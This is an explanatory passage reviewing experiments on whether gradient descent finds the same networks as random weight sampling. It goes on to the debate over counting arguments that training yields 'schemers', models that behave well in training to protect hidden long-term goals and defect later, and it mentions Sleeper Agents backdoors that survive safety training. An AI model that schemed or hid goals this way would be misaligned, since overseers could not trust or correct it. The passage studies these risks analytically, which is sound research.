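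Scherlis and Belrose estimate this figure by picking a random direction in the space of weights, moving along it until the behaviour changes by the permitted amount, recording the distance, and repeating. The volume of the region depends on these distances raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. The few longest directions therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using information from the training algorithm to sample more often in directions where the weights can move a long way. Their estimates are still very unlikely to be much too high but could be far too low, and the size of the error is unknown.

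The figure also depends on the threshold. Across the thresholds tested, the volume was roughly proportional to the threshold raised to the power of half the number of weights. At that rate, a threshold 100 times stricter would add about 31 million zeros to the odds.

A more basic limitation is that the region surrounds one setting of the weights, while a function's probability is the total over every setting that produces it. Reordering the units within a layer, together with their connections, gives other settings that compute the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, but counting them all makes almost no difference to odds with 360 million zeros. Nobody knows how much probability lies in settings that compute nearly the same function in some unrelated way.

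Odds of 1 in 10^360,000,000 correspond to about 1.2 billion bits, which is well above the model's description length. Writing down all 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes just under a billion bits, and the code that runs the model adds very little. This suggests that the estimate should not be read as a description length. Part of the difference may come from underestimating the volume, and part from the initial distribution, which gives very little probability to weights that have grown large in training.

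Training had to produce some particular network, as with the long strings in the toy prior, so the tiny probability does not mean that training was lucky to produce Pythia. Scherlis and Belrose do not estimate the separate probability of an acceptable set, which here is the chance of drawing any network that predicts text as well as Pythia.

Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image network with 3.4 million weights. They "poisoned" one by adding a penalty that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images, so that it fitted its ordinary training data but generalised badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume of weight space than the normal one, as a simplicity prior would predict if generalising badly takes a more complicated function. The difference remained when they measured behaviour only on images that had no part in the poisoning.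 For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, apparently because the penalty slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps.

Scherlis and Belrose also explain what else such a comparison needs to predict the outcome of training. The odds that training ends in one region rather than another equal the ratio of the regions' volumes multiplied by a second ratio, which compares how likely training is to end in each region relative to a random draw. Their method estimates the volumes but not the second ratio.

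## Whether gradient descent lands where random weights would

Gradient descent can find a function more or less often than guess-and-check does. Guess-and-check finds a function in proportion to its volume, which is the share of random weight settings that compute it, while gradient descent finds it in proportion to the share of starting points from which training ends there. A function could occupy a thousandth of the volume of all functions that fit the data and still be the end point for half of the starting points.

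The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. If so, gradient descent would usually generalise well even if it had no bias of its own towards any of these settings.

### The case for a close match

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both probabilities for the same functions. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 digits, each time from a new random start, and stopped each run once the network got every training digit right. They treated each pattern of answers on 100 test digits as one function, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions fit the training data.

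Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 examples is infeasible, so the random side of the comparison uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches randomly weighted networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

The two methods agreed closely, with an average error on the test digits of 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under either method, and a function's probability under one method was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. Only about one labelling in 8 × 10^24 has three or fewer errors, so treating all labellings as equally likely would have given badly wrong predictions for both methods.

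Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other versions of gradient descent, and with film reviews and photographs of clothing as data. They also tried the neural tangent kernel, an idealisation of gradient descent that assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The functions it found covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs, so random sampling was a better guide to real training than this idealisation. They concluded that the bias already present in random weights mainly determines what SGD learns, and that settings such as the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) make smaller differences.

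The agreement is less surprising than the number of functions suggests. In the same experiment, a network's errors on different test digits were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying 100 chances, one for each digit. Two learners that tend to get the same digits wrong will therefore give similar probabilities to thousands of functions. The experiment also could not measure how often SGD reaches functions with many errors, because none came up. Since a "function" here is only a set of answers on 100 ordinary digits, two networks that count as the same function may behave differently on other kinds of input.

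### Guess-and-check with sixteen images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022), after using guess-and-check on networks of finite width, drawing random weights until a network fit the training data. They compared these networks with SGD-trained networks that had a similar training loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights. The two groups of networks had similar test accuracy, so they concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024) describe and re-examine this work in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*.

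Peleg and Hein traced this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a wide range for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. The gradients then become so small that training practically stops, often with the boundary between the two classes still close to some examples.

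To test this, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Random fits scored 82.8 per cent on new images. SGD from the large starting weights scored 83.6 per cent, much as Chiang and colleagues had found. With starting weights of the size engineers normally use, SGD scored 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights did not help the random fits, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of these networks shrinks the outputs without changing which class scores highest. With each method at its best setting, random fits made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

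They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These already classified all 16 images correctly, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. The finished networks were no different from those that SGD produced from ordinary starting points. Gradient descent therefore moved away from typical fits towards unusually good ones, which occupied only a small part of the volume.

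This is strong evidence against a close match when examples are few. The architecture still matters, since random fits scored 82.8 per cent and a coin toss would score 50. Peleg and Hein separated the effect of SGD from that of the architecture by varying the network's width and depth. Widening the layers made SGD more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of random fits, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Adding layers made random fits worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute the harm to the architecture, at least with so little data.

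The 2020 comparison differed from this one in two ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Its main version required the Gaussian process to match numerical targets of +1 and −1, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output on the correct side of the boundary, however close to it. It also used 10,000 examples, while Peleg and Hein could use no more than 32 because the number of attempts guess-and-check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples.

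### Counting fits without drawing them

Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the conflict. They used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing), divided equally among ten classes. Fitting 600 images by labelling them at random would take 10^600 attempts on average, so they estimated how many networks fit the data by a method other than drawing networks at random.

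Each weight in the networks was either +1 or −1, so each network had a finite number of possible weight settings. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. Even the base network had 2^75,958 settings, a number with 22,866 digits. The task was to estimate how many of these settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, does this with a random walk. The program keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of the two accuracies, with every estimate starting at 1. At each step it flips a few weights, usually three to nine, and computes the new network's accuracies. If the estimate for the new combination is no higher than the estimate for the old one, it moves to the new network. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the old estimate divided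 by the new one. It then multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor, initially about 2.718, which makes later moves to that combination less likely.

These adjustments keep the walk from spending nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. It eventually visits every combination about equally often, and the estimates then give the relative number of networks with each combination. For example, if networks with 75 per cent test accuracy are a million times as common as those with 80 per cent, the walk visits both equally often only when the first estimate is a million times the second. Once the visits are roughly even, the program replaces the factor with its square root and repeats the process to refine the estimates. It stops when the factor differs from 1 by no more than about 1/130,000.

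To make this feasible, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges and swapped networks between them. They considered only networks that got at most five training images wrong and whose test accuracy fell within a range about ten percentage points wide around the most common value. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image with the average accuracy that gradient descent reached in networks of the same shape. The number of such networks falls so quickly above and below the most common accuracy that one picked at random would almost certainly score close to it. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step.

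| Images and network | 30 examples: random fit / gradient descent | 300 examples: random fit / gradient descent | 600 examples: random fit / gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
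| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent was ahead by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of each kind of fit matters more as data accumulate. The fits also became more alike as the training set grew, with test accuracies in a narrower range.

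The trend has exceptions. On MNIST, the deeper network's gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. When gradient descent used small batches instead of the whole training set, three of the six gaps rose between 300 and 600 examples. Gradient descent's accuracy varied a good deal between runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

A shrinking gap in percentage points can also be misleading, because two learners that both approach 100 per cent accuracy must end up close together. With 30 training examples from MNIST, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. Measured by this ratio, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST in all three networks. The results show that a random fit becomes a better guide to a trained network's accuracy as data accumulate, but 600 images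 is still a very small training set, and the results do not show that the two would eventually coincide.

Width had a different effect here than in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The wider network's random fits were more accurate than the base network's in five of the six comparisons. Pakman and colleagues think such differences depend on the particular networks and datasets. They also say they use binary networks to isolate a geometric effect, not to model modern large-scale training.

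### When random fits do better

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reported the result most favourable to the volume hypothesis. They call a network state high-entropy if states of its kind take up a large volume. They used a method related to Wang-Landau that works with continuous weights. On many tasks, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

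Pakman and colleagues treat these results as the large-data end of their trend, but the amount of data may not be the whole explanation. In the published version of their paper (2026), Yang and colleagues report that the advantage was larger in narrower networks. A small network may have less room for bad fits, in which case the number of examples relative to network size would matter more than the number of examples alone. The figures from Pakman and colleagues give this idea only mixed support. In their wider network, which had twice as many weights as the base network, gradient descent's lead over random fits was slightly smaller on MNIST at all three training set sizes, but slightly larger on Fashion-MNIST.

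An earlier experiment also supports the volume hypothesis. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied Wang-Landau sampling to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. The fits that occupied the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth. But Peleg and Hein found that extra depth made random fits worse, so the effect of depth evidently depends on the task or the kind of network.

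Gradient descent can even generalise worse than a random draw. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass before it can crystallise. Gradient descent reaches a fit so quickly that the network gets stuck in one that does not generalise, although fits that generalise take up more of the weight space. An experimental training method based on Wang-Landau sampling eliminated the delay. So a difference between training and sampling doesn't by itself show which generalises better.

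### What a random fit can guarantee

A proof can cover networks that are too large for guess-and-check. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network whose weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. They assume that a much smaller network could compute the target closely. If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n examples, then with high probability the error rate of the random fit is at most about

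w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof depends on the number of ways to build the small network into the large one. Buzaglo and colleagues made a similar argument for weights limited to a fixed list of values, where an unneeded connection can be exactly zero. A continuous weight has no chance of being exactly zero, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network keeps nearly the same behaviour when all its weights shift slightly. Each way of building it in therefore occupies a region with nonzero volume, and together these regions have more volume than the fits that generalise badly.

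Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep. The product of these four numbers is 300,000, and the large network has about 10 million weights. The guarantee therefore needs far fewer examples than there are weights, but it doesn't cover training sets of 16 or 600 images, so it doesn't conflict with the poor results of random fits there. The theorem also allows for wrong labels, but for a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is useful only if well under one label in 1,000 is wrong.

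The theorem shows that good generalisation doesn't require a clever training method, provided a small network can explain the data. Madhow and Wang say their random learner is impossible to run in practice, and they don't claim that gradient descent behaves like it.

### Poisoned networks and other bad fits

Scherlis and Belrose trained a poisoned image network that fitted its ordinary training data but did badly on new images. Such networks prove that bad fits exist and that gradient descent can reach them if the training objective rewards wrong answers on other inputs. They don't show how often ordinary training would end in a bad fit. Peleg and Hein credit Huang, Emam and colleagues with suggesting in 2020 that bad fits might take up less volume than good ones.

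In the even-and-odd experiment, Mingard and colleagues took labellings with every number of errors from 0 to 100 on the test digits and estimated the probability of each under the Gaussian process. The average probability of a labelling fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. There are vastly more labellings with about 50 errors than with two, but the fall was steep enough that a random fit would almost never have 50 errors. They could only conjecture that the same is true of SGD.

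With 16 images, guess-and-check usually found mediocre fits, and gradient descent improved them. A designer who worries about a particular bad function therefore has to ask both how much volume it takes up and whether training tends to move away from it, since knowing that the function exists answers neither question.

### Training as a search

Gradient descent can also be viewed as a search for a program. Each step starts from the current weights and can use only information about nearby ones, so the result depends on the path the weights take. On this view, predicting what training will find requires knowing both which functions are simple and which programs the network can reach through a series of small improvements.

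Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to training. For example, a ReLU network can have a spare unit that has no effect on the output. In one version, the unit is active but its outgoing weight is zero, and gradient descent can change that weight so that the unit affects the output. In another, the unit's total input is negative for every training example, so small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss and gradient descent does not change them. Guess-and-check accepts both networks, but they may compute different functions after further training.

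Peleg and Hein's experiment is direct evidence for this view. Changing only the size of the starting weights raised the accuracy of SGD from 83.6 to 96.3 per cent. The change had no effect on the probability of each function under random weights, so no count of random weights could have predicted the improvement. Singhal and colleagues' proof about parity is another example, since their simplified gradient descent may need an enormous number of examples to find a rule with a very short program. Functions whose outputs look random are probably also hard for gradient descent to find. A large network can store such a function in its weights, so the function has some prior probability, but a partly correct version may offer no improvement for gradient descent to follow.

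One objection to the search view is that it adds an unnecessary layer, because generalisation concerns what a network outputs, and a function's probability under random weights already includes every program that computes it. The reply is that gradient descent compares its current program only with close neighbours, not with all those programs. This is fair, but nobody has precisely defined the program that a set of weights contains, so it is difficult to turn the search view into a prediction, whereas the volume hypothesis produces numbers that an experiment can contradict.

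Another objection to sampling is that engineers find the choice of architecture matters. This is a good argument against a universal simplicity prior, under which architecture should hardly matter. But it is a weak argument for path dependence, because changing the architecture also changes which functions random weights produce. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch, to an image network, the best function they found became more probable under both training and random sampling.

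The experiments suggest that random weights explain much of why networks generalise better than chance. With enough data, they can also be used to predict quite well which test images a trained network will get wrong. The path gradient descent takes also matters, especially when there are few examples, and can improve or worsen generalisation.

### Larger models

These results provide little direct evidence about large language models, because the networks in the counting experiments had at most about a million weights and mostly classified small images.

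Developers also train language models in stages, starting with a long stage of predicting text and then adjusting the model on chosen examples or rewarding it for good answers. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, which are nothing like a random draw. If a volume argument applies to a later stage at all, it would have to concern the fits that training can reach from those weights, which none of the experiments described here measured.

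The measured volumes also depend on what counts as a "good fit". Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a network generalises depends on which new inputs one tests, not only on the training data. Their counts, like those in the other experiments, use test images of the same kind as the training images. Two groups of networks could be equally accurate on such images but take up very different volumes and behave differently on other kinds of input. A designer who cares about those other inputs would have to measure the volumes again with a different test.

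## The dispute over counting arguments for misaligned goals

Nobody has measured how much of a language model's weight space corresponds to each goal the model might acquire in training, so people who argue about which goals are likely have relied on much rougher counts. The best-known counting argument concludes that training may well produce schemers. Since 2024, its critics and defenders have disagreed about whether the count provides any evidence.

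### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode, or run through a task. Carlsmith distinguishes four classes of model that would earn high reward. A "training saint" wants gold coins in the episode, exactly what the developers reward. A misgeneralised model wants something else that nearly always leads it to the coins. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it get that later.

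Only fairly specific goals would lead saints, misgeneralised models and reward seekers to collect the coins. But a schemer would have a reason to collect coins now whether it wanted paperclips, staples or happiness for all time. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It assumes that scheming would help the model achieve its goal, for instance because good behaviour in training protects that goal from change.

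The argument counts only models that earn high reward, because training does not select models at random. Similarly, mechanics can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car, because they do not arrange the parts at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among all possible proteins to have arisen by chance. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who argues only that friendly goals are rare. It has less force against the strict argument, which already allows for selection by reward and claims that most of the models selected are schemers.

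Carlsmith himself does not accept the strict argument. It works if SGD is about equally likely to select any individual model that earns high reward, but SGD may favour one class of models over another. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat Mexican.

He also shows that a large ratio can matter little. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. (Carlsmith made up the ratio, and his figure for the number of steps comes from an informal conversation.) But the steps cancel the ratio only if something in training separates schemers from non-schemers. If both give the same outputs and do equally well on everything else that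 affects SGD, each step shrinks both groups by the same proportion, just as more examples from the 84 inputs never separate the majority function from "copy the first bit". Carlsmith thinks SGD might favour non-schemers because a schemer uses extra computation to work out when to behave well.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters here. A model could also behave well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't take that possibility seriously, since hardly any goals work that way. He describes the hazy argument as informal and unprincipled, and suspects that he finds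 it persuasive partly because he hears people discuss scheming so often.

The strict argument assumes that SGD is roughly equally likely to select any of the candidates. The hazy argument rests only on our ignorance of what SGD favours, so good evidence about that could overturn it.

### Fifty parameters

Carlsmith treats simplicity as a separate argument. If SGD favours simple models, schemers have an advantage, because SGD can give a schemer whichever long-term goal is simplest, while a training saint must have the goal the developers specified, which may be complicated. This explains something only if "simple" means something other than "probable beforehand", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm.

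He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, about one millionth of the model's parameters.

The true saving from a simpler goal should be much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to fake it. Hubinger suggests a goal could be a pointer to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits on average to specify one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

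Whether that is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simple algorithm leaves more parameters free to improve reward, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. But under a simplicity prior, a 50-bit saving multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. The saving could be negligible or overwhelming, depending on how steeply a real training process penalises complexity.

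These figures cover only the goal. A schemer must also reason about when to behave and when to defect. If that reasoning takes 60 more bits, the schemer's advantage by a factor of 2^50 becomes a disadvantage by a factor of 2^10. Carlsmith later wrote that this extra reasoning seems more important to him than the simpler goal.

If SGD is strongly biased toward simple goals and its path doesn't matter, the simplicity argument also has the odd implication that training should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained on gold coins but aims to maximise hydrogen, and he doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals related to the training task are simpler for the model to adopt, but then the goal the developers specified should be simpler to adopt too.

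### Christ, Luther and Pascal

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger estimates simplicity by counting. He compares a developer to God looking for a human who will do what God wants. A Christ has the same desires as God. A Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says, and a Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects to gain by it. There is essentially one way to be a Christ, because every desire has to match. There are more Luthers, because they can point to the Bible in different ways, and many more Pascals, because all sorts of desires could make obedience worthwhile.

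The talk then estimates the size of each class from the complexity of its simplest model. Under a simplicity prior, this is reasonable when one short program has most of the class's probability. It could badly underestimate a class whose probability comes from a large number of more complicated models, as might be true of the Pascals.

Carlsmith notes that Hubinger's simplified analysis gives every class the same world knowledge and planning procedure, so that only the contents of a "goal slot" differ. This leaves out any extra machinery that scheming requires. Without it, the count of Pascals resembles the bank's 20 loan conventions, where many equally simple settings all fit the data. Carlsmith's simplicity argument is closer to "copy the first bit", where one shorter rule is enough to beat the intended one.

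A critic of Carlsmith's report used an example to show how a counting argument can fail when it ignores the weights a network needs. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, an image generator asked for some other picture should first draw a llama in its early layers and then delete it, because there are many possible llamas and "just one" network that draws the requested picture directly. But drawing and deleting a llama takes weights that the direct network can leave free. If those weights have to take specific values, that requirement can easily lower the probability more than the variety of llamas raises it.

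### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* opens with a parody of such arguments. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas a network that overfits (fits its training data but fails on new inputs) can fail in almost any way. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one.

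Belrose and Pope apply this to networks that learned to add two four-digit numbers. Each number has 10,000 possible values, counting leading zeros, so there are 100 million problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, so a function can give any of 19,999 answers to each problem. That makes 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 training problems right.

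Belrose and Pope's software could not compute what share of these functions also get more than half of the other problems right, because the number was too close to zero, but we can bound it by hand. If N problems remain, there are fewer than 2^N ways to choose which ones are correct, and at most 19,999^(N/2) ways to answer the rest. The share is therefore below (2/√19,999)^N, or about 1 in 10^184,900,000, yet the trained networks did generalise to new problems.

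The essay also rules out the possibility that networks can't represent bad functions. The poisoned networks it describes scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50, while networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 per cent.

The parody refutes any argument that assigns the same probability to every function that fits the data. For addition, as for the majority function with 64 outputs revealed, the intended rule is probably the simplest one that fits, so it doesn't matter how many other rules also fit.

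The parody less clearly refutes an argument about schemers. An ordinary test exposes a network that overfits, because the network gives wrong answers to new problems of the same kind, but a schemer would pass that test. The success of trained networks on new sums is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave on inputs where a schemer would see a reason to behave differently. Belrose and Pope partly address this by citing work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance carries over well even to test sets that look fairly different from the training data. However, such test sets are still very different from a situation in which a model could gain power by misbehaving.

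One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that networks generalise today because researchers spent years finding ways to stop them overfitting, and that the first networks capable of scheming might likewise scheme until researchers learn to prevent it. The objection is partly right. In the experiment with 16 images, SGD did much better when the starting weights were the size engineers normally use. But randomly drawn networks that fitted the same images also did far better than chance, so much of the tendency to generalise was there already.

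### Doing without indifference

Belrose and Pope blame both failures on the principle of indifference, and they reject the principle altogether. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. A falling die turns through every orientation, so someone who treated all final orientations as equally likely would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. Anyone can also give any event a 50 per cent chance by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't". They conclude that the hazy argument fails along with the strict one, and that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

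In his reply, Carlsmith asks what should replace the principle. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give any particular resident a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to be fair, as people design dice. He also extends the story of Bob by supposing that the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob went golfing. It was still reasonable to expect the cinema, and we learn little from his choice about which restaurant he picked. In the same way, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a network.

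If the principle of indifference is wrong, then counting schemers gives no probability for scheming, low or high. Belrose and Pope therefore need other evidence for their estimate of 0.1 per cent, and some of it concerns the biases they attribute to neural networks. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming involves. They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must suddenly behave differently when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

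Neither consideration justifies such a low figure. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain of it over many steps, so the whole chain doesn't need to fit into one pass through the model's layers. Language models also already have to respond sharply to small changes in their input, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

Matthew Barnett agreed with Belrose and Pope that the strict counting argument is very weak and the hazy one weak, but he thought "no evidence" and 0.1 per cent both went too far. He found it more plausible that scheming would arise because developers accidentally reward it, for example through the data they choose. Belrose answered that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount, and that she saw no need to address accidental rewards without a concrete proposal for how they would arise. If Barnett is right, the number of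 possible models that scheme hardly matters, because a reward for scheming would favour schemers even if they were rare.

Carlsmith was more interested in the claim that SGD actively disfavours schemers. Inferring this from the claim that SGD doesn't overfit requires a property that SGD selects for and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers may be simple too.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that simplicity should favour overfitting, since a network that overfits can follow a very simple rule outside its training data, such as always giving the same output. This parody is weaker than the one about addition. Carlsmith replied that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to some very different function. A program that did so would need a rule for the training data, a rule for everything else, and a way to tell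 the two kinds of input apart, which would usually make it longer than a program that used the first rule throughout.

### Does a model have a goal slot?

A defender of counting might concede that the principle of indifference is unreliable for behaviour but still apply it to goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that we should apply the principle only to whatever is explanatorily basic. If a model had a slot containing its goal, and that goal explained its behaviour, Huemer's rule would let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions, so the parody about addition would no longer apply.

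To counter this, Belrose and Pope argue against what they call goal realism, the view that goals are basic to explaining behavior. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by different contexts, and that people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They add that a separate slot for goals would be inefficient, because a planner that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal and could not take shortcuts that work only for one task.

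They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not govern what a system does. In their example, a hospital program uses a language model to generate N surgical plans, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a very large N, they expect the program to choose plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits. The example shows that searching harder for the best-scoring plan need not lead to scheming. But a system trained to pursue goals through long tasks might work very differently from one that uses a narrow classifier to choose among a language model's plans.

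Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback argument, which anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference can ignore. She and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals. Barnett then wondered why the distinction between goal realism and reductionism mattered, since reductionists can also say that people and machines want things. Carlsmith gave the example of someone who buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. The person explicitly represents the goal and how the ticket will achieve it, and the goal plainly helps to explain the purchase.

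If Belrose and Pope are right that models have no goal slots, then it makes no sense to count the possible contents of a slot, as the tally of Christs and Pascals does. But the original difficulty remains, because we can state it entirely in terms of behaviour. In the maze with red doors, we can ask where the trained agent would go if the doors were blue, without deciding whether it "really" wants doors or red things.

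Belrose and Pope discuss a similar case from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether frogs aim at flies or at small black dots, given that snapping at either catches the same flies. They reply that the question has no precise answer and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good reply to Fodor's puzzle about content, but it reassures a developer only if the situations a model will meet resemble its training. Belrose and Pope list how models behave in unfamiliar situations as an open question.

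### Functions, programs or weights

Hubinger replied that the parody makes a mathematical mistake. He gave the example of a learner that sees points arranged in a line. Many programs draw that line, and they outnumber the programs that memorise the points because the line's short program leaves so many bits free. The mistake is to count the line as only one way to fit the points, count many ways to memorise them because a memoriser can do anything elsewhere, and conclude that the learner will memorise. A sound count predicts that networks will generalise, and in Hubinger's view the failure of an unsound count doesn't discredit counting in general.

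One of the essay's two authors answered that the overfitting argument was a parody and was meant to be unsound. The author also denied that results about programs apply to neural networks, because training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that he was using program length only as a convenient example, that one could easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he objected to reasoning without any consistent measure.

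A function with a short program, such as parity, can be very improbable in a circuit of fixed size. But Mingard and colleagues' seven-bit network also had a fixed size, and with random weights it could still favour simple functions about as steeply as a simplicity prior would.

The two sides were closer on what to count than their tone suggested. A commenter who had read a draft of the essay said that the draft faulted both counting arguments for counting functions instead of settings of the weights. Hubinger said he would have been much happier with that diagnosis, and that the arguments he liked had always been about weights. The commenter then asked how there could be only one saint when many settings of the weights compute the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level in a talk.

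That answer explains the wording but leaves a gap in the argument. The talk counts kinds of desire, and nobody has shown that a kind with more members occupies more of a network's weight space. When someone suggested using the Gaussian process that approximates networks with random weights, Hubinger agreed that this was exactly the sort of count he had in mind. He added that it is hard to connect such a prior to a model's high-level properties, which include deceptiveness. So neither side has calculated a probability of scheming from an actual network.

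The March 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, inspired by an earlier draft of the essay, concludes that the prominent counting arguments for deceptive alignment provide roughly no evidence. It also raises a practical concern that lobbyists and researchers were asking policymakers in Washington for measures based partly on unsound arguments.

Hubinger acknowledged that he had no conclusive mathematical case and said he now expected more from experiments than from theory. He pointed to his team's Sleeper Agents work, which trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. In the larger models, safety training did not remove the deceptive reasoning. A critic in the thread objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in themselves. The result is useful evidence about how well deception persists once a model has it, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary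 training would produce deception, which is what the counting argument is about.

### When the model can already scheme

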